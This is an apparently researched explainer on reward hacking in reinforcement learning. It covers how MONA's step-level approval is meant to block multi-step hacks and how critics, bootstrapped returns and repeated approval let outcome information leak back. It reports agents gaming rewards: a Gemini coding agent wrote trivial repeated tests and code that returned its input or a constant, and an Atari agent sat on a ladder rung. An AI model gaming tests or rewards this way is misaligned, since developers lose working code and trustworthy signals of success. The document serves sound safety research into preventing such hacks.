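# How outcome information gets back into step-level rewards through value estimates and what the approver sees

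## How step-level rewards are meant to keep final outcomes out of training

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function or a human rater scores the result, and the training algorithm makes highly scored behavior more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach language models to write code, solve math problems and operate computers, often in tasks that take many actions.

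The reward rarely captures exactly what the developers want, so an agent can find behavior that scores well but that the developers would reject if they understood it. This is called reward hacking. In a long task, an early action can set up a hack that raises the reward only several actions later, and a reviewer who looks at the early action may see nothing wrong with it. One proposed defense is to score each action separately, by how useful it looks for the rest of the task, and to keep the final result out of training. The agent then gains nothing by setting up a hack. But if the scores come from a source that already contains information about outcomes, the agent again has an incentive to set up hacks.

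### How late rewards reach early actions

A step is one action by the agent, bounded by a reward or by a response from the environment. Designers choose its size, which might be one turn of dialogue, one web request or one block of code. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The value function gives the expected sum of future rewards from each state if the agent follows a given policy from there.

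Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that picks, in each state, the action with the best total of present and future reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give a formula for this goal, which term by term comes to

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^{2}r_{i+2}+\cdots+\gamma^{T-i}r_{T}\big]\Big)$$

Here π is the policy, s_i the state at step i, r(s_i, a) the reward for taking action a there, r_{i+1} the reward one step later, and T the last step. The second term is the value of the next state. Policy gradient methods, which are common for language models, pursue this goal by running the agent through a whole attempt, adding up the rewards that followed each action, and raising or lowering that action's probability accordingly. Value iteration suits small problems where a computer can list every state. It works backward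 from the end of the task, carrying reward one step earlier in each round of calculation. With either method, a reward at the last step changes what the agent does at the first step.

In an invented example, a coding agent first writes tests for a programming problem, and an approver (the person, model or procedure that scores a single step) rates them. The agent then writes code and gets a reward equal to the share of its own tests that the code passes. Thorough tests get an approval of 0.9 but are hard to pass, so the code later gets a reward of only 0.5. Trivial tests get a slightly lower approval of 0.8, but any code passes them, so the later reward is 1.

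| Tests the agent writes | Approval for the tests | Later reward for the code | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Trivial | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Training on the sum teaches the agent to write trivial tests, which total 1.8 compared with 1.4 for thorough ones. Training the first action on its approval alone teaches the agent to write thorough tests, which score 0.9 compared with 0.8 for trivial ones. The two procedures differ in their optimization horizon, the number of steps ahead over which the training objective counts reward for an action. Discounting falls between the two. With a discount factor γ, the total is 0.9 + 0.5γ for thorough tests and 0.8 + γ for trivial ones, so trivial tests win when γ exceeds 0.2. This threshold is low because thorough tests lead by only 0.1 in approval, while trivial tests gain 0.5 more in later reward.

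### Myopic optimization and approval

Farquhar and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, named their method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Myopic optimization means training each action only on the reward for its own step, with nothing passed back from later steps. By itself this would leave an agent with little reason to do useful preparation, because the benefits of preparation come later. The approver supplies the missing foresight by estimating how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The objective becomes

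$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{\pi}\left(r^{I}(s_i,\pi(s_i))+r^{A}(s_i,\pi(s_i))\right)$$

where r^I is the instantaneous reward for the step and r^A is the approval. In practice a single score can do both jobs.

In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two ways a trained agent can come to take account of the future. In foresight-via-reward, whoever sets the reward predicts which actions will prove useful and scores them higher. In foresight-via-optimization, the algorithm learns which actions lead to reward later by adding up the rewards that follow them. Foresight-via-optimization gives reinforcement learning most of its power, but it also produces strategies that no human predicted. MONA relies entirely on foresight-via-reward. An agent trained this way can still carry out a long plan, but training rewards the plan only to the extent that each step makes sense to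 the approver.

Rewarding every step does not by itself keep final outcomes out of training. Developers who rate intermediate steps, a practice called process supervision, often feed the ratings into ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds them to later rewards. Training then rewards the agent for finding a process that both looks good and leads to a high final score, such as a well-disguised hack.

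The paper's central distinction is between single-step and multi-step reward hacks. A single-step hack is one undesired action that scores highly by itself. A multi-step hack is an undesired strategy whose high return depends on at least two steps together, none of which is enough alone. Writing trivial tests and then careless code is a multi-step hack. The tests alone earn no code reward, and the careless code would fail thorough tests, but together they earn full marks. MONA defends only against multi-step hacks. Its proponents expect that people can judge one action more reliably than a long sequence, and that a hack confined to one action usually does less damage.

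### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on a real version of the coding task. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, as the agent and 1,149 short Python problems as data, keeping 500 for evaluation. In the first step, the agent wrote ten tests for a problem stated in plain language. A fixed language model rated each test for validity and correctness, but not for coverage, meaning how much of the problem the tests exercise together. In the second step, the agent wrote code, and its reward was the fraction of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. The reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code.

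The model could already solve most problems of this sort, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training. They believe this subtly changed how the agent explored.

MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards. For MONA, the researchers split each trajectory into single-step episodes before updating the policy, so the reward for the code trained only how the agent wrote code. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, that reward also trained how it wrote tests. The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds and measured the agents by both the reward observed in training and separate, high-quality tests not used in training.

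Ordinary reinforcement learning earned a higher observed reward than MONA, but it did badly on the held-out tests and produced clearly worse code. In the transcripts from about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent, asked to sort a list of numbers, wrote the same test ten times using an already sorted list, then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Later, the ordinary agent settled into repeating one test and returning a constant that satisfied it. Both agents had tried such hacks during training, so MONA's better result did not come from never encountering them.

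The ratings gave no credit for coverage, so ten copies of one correct test could score as well as ten different tests. The pressure toward trivial tests came from the code reward, including its length penalty, which favored the shortest function that would pass. MONA removed that pressure but added none toward thorough tests, so the wider variety in the MONA agent's tests probably reflects habits the model had before training. The approver in the numerical example, by contrast, gives thorough tests a higher score.

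The experiment shows that, with the feedback held fixed, passing reward backward can cause a multi-step hack and not passing it backward can prevent one. It gives little evidence of how often such hacks arise elsewhere, because the researchers designed the task to make hacking easy to provoke and see. They found the same contrast in a two-step loan-decision task and in a small gridworld.

### What MONA leaves open, and whether anyone uses it

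An agent trained with MONA is still rewarded for making a single action score as well as possible. In the coding task, it can write a function that recognizes each test input and returns the stored answer. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the agent did this in some cases, although the length penalty made it a poor strategy overall. MONA does not address this problem, but smaller steps and better-equipped approvers can reduce it.

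MONA also lowers performance, because an approver will not reward a good action without seeing why it is good. The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so letting the program find moves that nobody understood did no harm. When the reward may be wrong, a strategy that nobody understands could be a discovery or a hack, and MONA gives up both.

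The researchers thought this was a bad trade for the systems of 2025. They considered the reward hacking of the time detectable and fixable, advised developers to improve monitoring first, and proposed MONA as preparation for much more capable systems. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise presented MONA as research in an overview of its safety work that April. No laboratory appears to have since reported training its models this way, and one of the paper's authors wrote under the blog post that the core team had moved on to other things. Follow-up experiments are also scarce, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, is limited to the gridworld.

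The premise that current risks were limited has held up less well. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking in recent frontier models that has become more sophisticated and in some cases caused real-world incidents. MONA would apply only to those hacks that need several steps.

### Incentives as paths in a diagram

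A causal influence diagram can make the argument for MONA more exact. It is a picture of a decision problem, with one node for the agent's decision, one or more for its reward, and others for whatever else matters. Arrows run from causes to effects. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Suppose the agent could choose an action purely for its effect on some variable X, while everything else responded to its original action. The agent has an incentive to control X if that choice would change the expected reward under every optimal policy.

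Everitt and colleagues proved a test for when this can happen. A diagram with a single decision allows an incentive to control X if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through X, to the reward. Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts influence a user's opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the system may earn more reward by manipulating opinions. The designers can remove this path by rewarding the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. This works only if the predictions do not reflect changes of opinion that earlier posts caused. Farquhar and colleagues regard this design as a special case of MONA, with the environment's reward left out.

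For ordinary reinforcement learning the diagram contains the chain

$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow s_j \rightarrow r_j$$

where a_i is the action and s_i now denotes the state directly after it. Every later state and reward lies on such a chain, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, the only rewards that train a_i are r_i^I and r_i^A, and both depend on s_i alone. Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper follows at once: the agent has control incentives on s_i and on those two rewards, and none on later states or later rewards. In the coding task, the path that ran from the tests through the code to the final score no longer leads to anything that trains the tests.

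The theorem is about incentives, not behavior, so an agent could still stumble on a multi-step hack in which each step happens to look good, or pursue one because of goals it acquired some other way. The theorem also leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead the approver about the current step. This kind of diagram shows only whether the structure permits an incentive, not how strong the incentive is.

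### Outcome leaks

Theorem 3.1 also assumes that the diagram is right, and in particular that no arrow runs from later states into the approval. Farquhar and colleagues make this a rule for approvers, whose approval must not depend on observing the consequences of the agent's action. The approver may reason about what an action is likely to lead to, or listen to the agent's explanation of it, but may not score the action by its observed result. The rule excludes several popular ways of generating step scores automatically, including those that work backward from final answers.

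An outcome leak is any route by which the consequences of an action change the score that trains that action, beyond what the approver could foresee and understand. This can happen even when the training algorithm is perfectly myopic, because the approval itself can include the later reward. The leak doesn't have to be large. In the coding example, if the approver adds more than 0.2 of the eventual code reward to its rating of the tests, trivial tests become the better choice, by the same arithmetic as for the discount factor.

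The theorem still holds when approval uses some information about consequences, since approval in the diagram already depends on the state directly after the action. In the comments on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah recommended showing that state to the overseer of a computer-use agent, because doing so seemed safe and would prevent simple mistakes such as approving a click on the wrong link.

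Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA yields an optimal policy if the approval for an action equals the expected value of the next state under an optimal policy. If the approval instead uses the value function of some expert policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results measure performance by the reward as written, including any flaws. In the coding example, the value of the next state is the code reward still to come, which is 0.5 after thorough tests and 1.0 after trivial ones. An approver that added those values to its ratings would get 1.4 and 1.8 again, and a one-step learner would write the trivial tests.

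## Short returns completed with a learned value estimate

The value of the next state can enter a step's score even if the approver leaves it out. Many training algorithms add up the rewards from only a few steps after each action and estimate the rest with a critic, a learned estimate of the value function. If the critic was trained on final results, those results influence the score of every action, even though the algorithm can look myopic because it never waits for the end of the task.

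### The critic term in an n-step return

Let s_t be the state in which the agent takes action a_t, and r_t the reward for that action. The n-step return is the sum of the next n rewards, completed with the critic's estimate V of everything after them:

$$G_t^{(n)}=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\cdots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n-1}+\gamma^{n}V(s_{t+n})$$

The last term uses the critic's estimate in place of rewards not yet observed, which is called bootstrapping. Developers bootstrap because the results of complete attempts vary with luck, and a critic that averages over many attempts gives a steadier training signal.

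Suppose the critic is exact for the agent's current policy, so that V(s_{t+n}) equals the expected discounted sum of all rewards from step t+n onward. Substituting that sum for the last term gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[G_t^{(n)}\mid s_t,a_t\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^{2}r_{t+2}+\cdots\mid s_t,a_t\big]$$

The right side contains every later reward and no longer depends on n. Even the one-step return, r_t + γV(s_{t+1}), has the same expected value as the return from a complete attempt. Changing n changes how much of the training signal comes from observed rewards and how much from prediction, without changing the optimization horizon.

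The critic can learn this without complete returns. In one-step temporal-difference learning, each update moves V(s_t) toward r_t + γV(s_{t+1}). The final reward first changes the value of the last state. On a later attempt, the value of the preceding state moves toward that new value, and further attempts carry the change back to the first state.

In the coding example, the approver gives thorough tests 0.9 and trivial tests 0.8. The code later earns 0.5 after thorough tests and 1.0 after trivial ones. If a critic has learned a fraction c of those later rewards, a one-step learner without discounting compares 0.9 + 0.5c with 0.8 + c.

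| Critic accuracy c | Thorough tests | Trivial tests | Tests the agent learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Thorough |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Thorough |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Either |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.30 | Trivial |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.80 | Trivial |

Trivial tests win once c exceeds 0.2, and a critic can reach that level within three visits to each state. If its estimates start at zero and each visit moves them a tenth of the way toward the observed code reward, c is 0.19 after two visits and 0.27 after three.

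A critic can also be badly wrong and still have this effect. If it overestimates both states by 10, the difference between them stays the same. Trivial tests get the higher return whenever the critic values the state after them more than 0.1 above the state after thorough tests, and the true difference is 0.5.

### Discounts, baselines and advantage estimates

Policy gradient methods usually train an action on its advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state. A simple estimate of the advantage is the one-step residual

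$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Schulman and colleagues introduced a more general version in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). It adds up the residuals from step t onward, with weights that shrink by a factor γλ at each step:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

The parameter λ ranges from 0 to 1. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the discounted sum of all observed rewards minus V(s_t). At λ = 0, only δ_t remains. This setting is easy to mistake for myopic optimization because δ_t includes no observed reward after r_t.

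The critic appears twice in δ_t, and its two appearances have different effects. The term V(s_t) is a baseline. It describes the state before the action, so it is the same whichever action the agent picks. In a policy gradient, its average contribution is

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s_t)\,V(s_t)=V(s_t)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_t)=V(s_t)\,\nabla 1=0$$

A baseline reduces noise without favoring any action, even if the critic learned it from final results. The term V(s_{t+1}) estimates the value of the state after the action. Different actions lead to different states, so this term can favor an action based on the rewards that come later.

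Language models often receive a single reward at the end of a response. For this case, with γ = 1, the technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) gives the residual at every step before the last as V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), the change in the critic's forecast of the final reward. With λ = 0, this change would be the only training signal for those steps, and it would come from the outcome by way of the critic.

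According to *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, a discount factor γ below 1 biases the policy gradient no matter how accurate the critic is, but a λ below 1 does so only if the critic is inaccurate. This is because γ changes how much later rewards count, while λ changes only how the algorithm estimates their total. Setting γ to 0 cuts the horizon to one step, since it removes V(s_{t+1}) and all later residuals and leaves r_t − V(s_t).

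*SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, gives a bound on the error that a critic introduces. If the critic is never wrong by more than ε, the bias of the advantage estimate is at most

$$\frac{1+\gamma-2\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,\epsilon=\epsilon+\frac{\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,\epsilon$$

The first ε on the right comes from the baseline, which cancels out of the policy gradient. The remainder comes from values of later states. At λ = 0 this remainder is γε, which goes to zero as the critic improves, so training more closely matches ordinary full-horizon reinforcement learning.

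Experiments on simulated robots fit this account. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), smaller values of λ led to faster progress early in training but worse final performance than larger values. None of these experiments used λ to make agents ignore the future.

| Setting | Signal that trains a_t | Do later rewards affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | r_t − V(s_t) | No |
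| True end after every step | r_t − V(s_t) | No |
| n = 1, completed with a critic | r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) | Yes, through the critic |
| λ = 0 | r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) | Yes, through the critic |
| λ = 1 | All discounted rewards from r_t on, minus V(s_t) | Yes, directly |

### Approval equal to the optimal value

An approver can supply the same term that a critic does. In the extreme case, approval equals the optimal value of the next state, and Theorem C.3 of the MONA paper (Farquhar and colleagues) shows that this yields an optimal policy.

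The proof takes two steps. Write v* for the optimal value function, s′ for the next state, and Q*(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. With v* as approval, the MONA objective becomes

$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s)=\arg\max_a\Big(r^I(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[v^*(s')\big]\Big)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

By Bellman's optimality principle, a policy that picks the action with the highest Q* in every state is optimal. (The paper leaves out the discount factor. With discounting, the approval would have to be γ times the value.)

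The same proof applies when the written reward is flawed. If a multi-step hack earns the highest written return, then v* is high in the states that set up the hack, Q* is highest for the actions that lead there, and a one-step learner will carry out the hack. Perfect information about value under a flawed reward is therefore enough to undo MONA's protection completely.

Theorem 3.1 still holds in this case, because the only input to v* is the state directly after the action. The agent has an incentive to control that state, which in a multi-step hack contains the preparation, such as a file of trivial tests. An approver who consulted a table of exact values could score the action without observing any of its consequences, but would not understand why it leads to reward.

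A value function is only as safe as the reward and policy it is based on. In their gridworld, Farquhar and colleagues derived approval from the value function of a policy that behaves as intended, so high values indicated progress on the real task.

### How accurate the critic has to be

Critics are never exact, so it matters how much of the full-horizon incentive an approximate one restores. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) studied this in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, though their aim was to help robots learn faster by combining expert demonstrations with reinforcement learning. They assumed a value estimate within ε of v* and an agent that looks k steps ahead and uses the estimate for everything beyond.

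With an exact estimate, they showed, looking one step ahead is enough to find an optimal policy. With an error of at most ε, the loss compared with an optimal policy is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma^{k}}\,\epsilon$$

The bound follows from comparing the agent's policy with an optimal one over the first k steps. Replacing v* with the estimate at the end of those steps changes either policy's score by at most γ^k ε. The agent's policy scores highest under the estimate, so its true score is at most 2γ^k ε below the optimal policy's over this stretch. The same argument applies to each later block of k steps, with a further factor of γ^k each time, and the geometric series 2γ^k ε(1 + γ^k + γ^{2k} + …) sums to the bound.

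With γ = 0.99, the bound is 198ε for one step of lookahead, about 19ε for 10 steps, 3.1ε for 50 and 1.2ε for 100. A longer lookahead makes the agent less dependent on the critic. Reducing the critic's error lowers the loss in direct proportion at any lookahead length.

Sun and colleagues also constructed a task in which one-step lookahead does as badly as the bound allows. The task has a row of good states, each with a cost of 0, and a row of bad states, each with a cost of 1. The agent can always choose which row to enter next. The true future cost is 0 from a good state and 1 from a bad one, but the estimate is slightly above 0.5 for good states and slightly below 0.5 for bad ones. No estimate is off by much more than 0.5, yet the ranking is backward, so the agent chooses the bad row every time. As in the coding example, the harm depends on how the critic ranks states as well as on the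 size of its errors.

These bounds measure loss by the written reward, so in a hackable task a small enough loss implies hacking. Suppose the best hack earns Δ more than any policy that never hacks. If the bound is smaller than Δ, the trained agent must hack at least some of the time, because no policy that never hacks gets that close to the optimum. The coding task has only two steps, so a similar but simpler argument limits the loss to 2ε. The hack earns 0.4 more there, so any critic with errors below 0.2 must produce it. For the critic scaled by c, the largest error is 1 − c, which guarantees the hack once c exceeds 0.8. Hacks can appear well before the bound guarantees them, and this one appears at c = 0.2 because scaling down both values keeps their order.

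Two assumptions limit how far the result applies to large models. First, Sun and colleagues assume that a single policy can make the best k-step choice in every state. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) points out that this may be impossible for a policy with a fixed set of parameters, such as a neural network. Second, the bound is for estimates of the optimal value, while a critic trained alongside an agent estimates the value of the agent's current policy. These two values get closer only as the policy improves. If the agent looks ahead in a learned simulator, *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) adds terms to the bound for simulator errors and imperfect planning.

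Sun and colleagues tested the idea on simulated control tasks with 25 random seeds per method. They trained an expert, fitted a critic to its recorded attempts, and then trained new agents using only that critic and k steps of reward. In Mountain Car, where reward came only on success, agents that counted just one step of reward (k = 1) did well on average. In the tasks with continuous movement, the critic was much less accurate and agents with k = 1 learned very little. Agents needed a k of roughly 20 to 30 percent of the full task to perform well there. A poor critic therefore shortens the effective horizon, but the agent also fails at the task, and the protection from the shorter horizon disappears as the critic improves.

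### Boundaries between single-step episodes

MONA shortens the horizon by splitting the data into single-step sub-episodes and training on them with a standard policy gradient algorithm. In the coding experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also trained a value estimator alongside the agent, at ten times the agent's learning rate. A value estimator does no harm in MONA as long as nothing crosses the boundary between sub-episodes.

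The boundary has to do two jobs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual backward recursion for advantages,

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda(1-d_{t+1})\hat A_{t+1}$$

where the flag d_{t+1} is 1 if the episode ended and 0 otherwise. At the end of an episode, the flag stops the advantages of later steps from reaching earlier ones. But δ_t itself contains γV(s_{t+1}), and the trainer must set that term to zero as well. If it stops the recursion and keeps the term, it computes exactly the λ = 0 estimate, with all later rewards included through the critic.

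This mistake is easy to make because an episode can end for two reasons. After a true end, such as winning or losing a game, no reward can follow, so the next state's value should be zero. A time limit only interrupts a task that would have continued. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it makes sense to complete the return with the critic's estimate after a time limit, because otherwise the agent would learn to treat the limit as a true end. A single-step sub-episode looks like an interrupted task, so a developer might mark its end as a time limit, which would cancel the myopia in a trainer that bootstraps at time limits.

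The critic would still learn about the outcome if sub-episodes were short. In the coding task, the sub-episode for the code starts from the state after the tests. The critic learns to estimate the code reward from that state, and the trainer then adds this estimate to the score of the tests. In longer tasks, this repeats at every boundary until the final reward affects the score of the first step.

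Farquhar and colleagues do not report how they marked the ends of their sub-episodes. They used PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm, from the stable_baselines3 library for one set of gridworld runs. Their MONA agents learned the intended behavior while agents trained with ordinary PPO learned the hack, which suggests that later rewards did not cross the sub-episode boundaries in those runs.

Developers can check their trainer with a two-step task in which every first action earns zero reward and the second reward depends only on the first action. For a myopic learner, no reward difference favors any first action, so its preferences should drift at random. If it reliably learns the first action that leads to the higher second reward, reward is crossing the boundary between the steps.

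### Value functions with a fixed horizon

A hard cut after one step is sometimes too restrictive. Developers may want an agent to take account of the next five steps and nothing further. An ordinary critic cannot provide this, because its estimate covers the whole future. De Asis and colleagues describe an alternative in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which is to learn a separate value function for each horizon. Let V^h(s) be the expected sum of the next h rewards from state s. Each function learns from the one below it:

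$$V^{0}(s)=0,\qquad V^{h}(s_t)\leftarrow r_t+\gamma V^{h-1}(s_{t+1})$$

V^1 is trained to predict only the next reward, V^2 to predict the next reward plus what V^1 predicts afterward, and so on. Ordinary temporal-difference learning trains a function toward its own predictions, which can make learning unstable. De Asis and colleagues wanted to avoid that instability, so no function here is trained on its own predictions. This also keeps information from beyond a function's horizon from affecting its estimate, which makes the method useful for limiting an agent's horizon.

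If a developer trains each action on r_t + γV^{h−1}(s_{t+1}), exactly h rewards count. With h = 1, the agent in the coding example compares 0.9 with 0.8 and writes thorough tests. With h = 2, the code reward counts in full, so the agent writes trivial tests. The method only limits the agent to the horizon the developer chose, which may still be unsafe. It also fails if the individual rewards already contain information about outcomes, because V^1 will then include that information too.

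Farquhar and colleagues used the same principle in their gridworld. They set all initial values to zero and ran value iteration for a set number of rounds, each of which added one step to the horizon.

### Adding approval once, at the end

MONA's version of a medium horizon goes by the name M-step myopia. The agent counts the rewards of the next several steps and then adds approval. With r^I_j and r^A_j for the reward and the approval at step j, the objective is

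$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r^I_i+\gamma r^I_{i+1}+\cdots+\gamma^{M}r^I_{i+M}\big]+r^A_{i+M+1}\Big)$$

This has the form of an n-step return with the approver's judgment in place of the critic. (The sum as printed contains M + 1 rewards, although the researchers count plain MONA as M = 1 in the experiments.) A discount factor reduces the weight of distant rewards gradually, whereas here nearby rewards keep most of their weight and rewards past the horizon have no direct influence.

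Rewards beyond the horizon can still affect an action indirectly. Suppose the agent counts rewards over three steps at a time. Its action at step 1 depends on rewards up to step 3, and its action at step 3 depends on rewards up to step 5. When training adjusts the first action to suit what the agent will do at step 3, the reward at step 5 indirectly influences the first action too. Farquhar and colleagues call the resulting dynamics hard to predict, though probably more benign than full-horizon optimization.

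A longer horizon doesn't always raise the return. In an example from the MONA paper, an agent chooses once between two three-step paths. A one-step agent picks the upper path and gets the maximum return of 91, while a two-step agent picks the lower one and gets −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower one would produce this result, because the upper path's total is higher after one step, lower after two and higher again after three. For the same reason, the researchers could not prove that a short horizon rules out hacks longer than itself, since an agent may start one by accident when its first steps happen to score well.

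The formula adds approval once, after the last counted reward. Each approval already includes an estimate of later reward, so an agent that collected approval at five steps in a row would count much of the same future reward five times.

As described, the paper's gridworld algorithm seems to count approval in every round of value iteration, because it adds approval to the reward before running M rounds. This makes no difference when M = 1. With longer horizons, some of the agent's behavior could come from the repeated approval rather than from longer foresight.

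### What happens when approvals add up

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* how damaging repeated counting can be. They study an agent whose reward function wrongly mixes the reward people want with the value of states that only lead to it.

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. When it tries to move on, it has a small probability p of reaching an intermediate state with reward −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which has a large reward K and leads back to the common state. The best policy always moves on and earns an average of p(K − 1)/(1 + 2p) per step. The worst policy goes to the intermediate state and stays there, earning −1 per step.

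With p = 0.01 and K = 100, the best policy earns about 0.97 per step. If the designers mistakenly give the intermediate state a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal, staying there earns 5 per step under the flawed reward. Moving on earns only about 1.03 per step, because each visit to the goal requires a long wait in the common state. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step.

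Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes this. Marklund and colleagues define the degree of conflation β as the weight of the value function in the flawed reward:

$$c\,\hat r+k=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

Here r is the true reward, r̂ the flawed one and V_* the optimal value function, while c > 0 and k allow for changes of scale. The theorem is that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximizes r̂ earns −1 if K is large enough and p small enough. Marklund and colleagues prove in the extended version that p below β/3 and K above 9/β² are sufficient. When β = 0.5, these limits are about 0.17 for p and 36 for K. When β = 0.1, they are about 0.03 and 900.

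The theorem assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, but the same three states also show what happens over short horizons. Let approval for an action equal the expected optimal value of the next state. With p = 0.01, K = 100 and the common state's value set to zero, the intermediate state is worth about 97.1 and the goal about 99.0. An agent in the intermediate state can move or stay. The table gives the best total it can reach after each choice, including the ordinary rewards.

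| Steps counted | Approval at every step: move | Approval at every step: stay | Approval once at the end: move | Approval once at the end: stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0 | 96.1 | 98.0 | 96.1 |
| 2 | 198.0 | 194.1 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| 3 | 199.0 | 294.1 | 100.0 | 98.0 |

With approval at every step, moving scores higher when the agent counts one or two steps, but staying scores much higher when it counts three. The agent then plans to stay now and move later, but at the next step it faces the same choice with three new steps ahead, so it stays again and never reaches the goal. With approval once at the end, moving scores about 2 higher at every horizon. The approver's judgments are perfectly accurate in both cases, and this time the written reward has no flaw, so the failure comes entirely from adding up the judgments.

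An approver can also avoid this by scoring the change in value an action causes, V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), instead of the value of the resulting state. When these changes are added up over several steps, the values in between cancel, leaving the value of the final state minus that of the starting state. The starting value is a baseline that doesn't affect the choice, so this amounts to adding approval once at the end. For a learner that counts only one step, scoring the change is equivalent to scoring the resulting state.

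Marklund and colleagues report a related 2024 finding by Knox and colleagues that using the optimal advantage as a reward preserves the optimal policies. This works because the best action scores zero and every other action scores less, so an agent gains nothing by delaying. But Knox and colleagues also found that agents did poorly in a set of episodic tasks when the learned reward only approximated the optimal advantage. The cancellation also leaves the final value in place, so if that value comes from a critic trained on a hackable outcome, the agent still has an incentive to hack.

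Human feedback can unintentionally introduce the same mixture. People comparing two short clips of behavior often consider what each clip is likely to lead to. Marklund and colleagues model such a person as judging each clip by its n-step return, with the optimal value function as the final term. Standard methods for learning a reward from comparisons assume that people judge only the rewards within the clip. If each clip shows one transition, the comparisons link all the states, and data are unlimited, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, the agent then stays in the intermediate state when p is small, even if K is only slightly above 1. Longer clips yield a mixture of reward and value.

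The paper has less evidence from working systems. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games using rewards learned from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to cross a ladder to fetch a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting learned reward for a position that people had valued only as a route to the key. Marklund and colleagues expect this problem wherever rewarding states are hard to revisit and valuable stepping stones are easy to revisit, but they proved Theorem 1 only for their example. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict to describe real learned rewards exactly.

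### Using a frozen critic to reject training data

A critic can also protect against reward hacking if it learned its values before the agent discovered the hack. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, use an n-step estimate to decide which experiences an agent may learn from. They first train a reward model and a critic on data without hacks. Whenever the agent later receives a reward that differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the method makes two copies of the agent. It trains one copy with the new experience and one without it, for the same number of updates. It then scores both on simulated attempts of n steps:

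$$\hat G_n=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{t}\hat R(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^{n}Q(s_n,a_n)$$

R̂ is the reward model, and Q is the critic's value for a state and action. Both stay frozen while the method compares the two copies. If the copy that learned from the new experience scores lower than the other, the method discards the experience.

If the estimate is always within ε of the true return, the method rejects every experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The size of ε depends on both learned parts:

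$$\epsilon\le\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R+\gamma^{n}\epsilon_Q$$

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the critic. Each extra simulated step relies more on the reward model and less on the critic. With γ = 0.99, longer simulations tighten the bound if the critic's error is more than 100 times that of the reward model.

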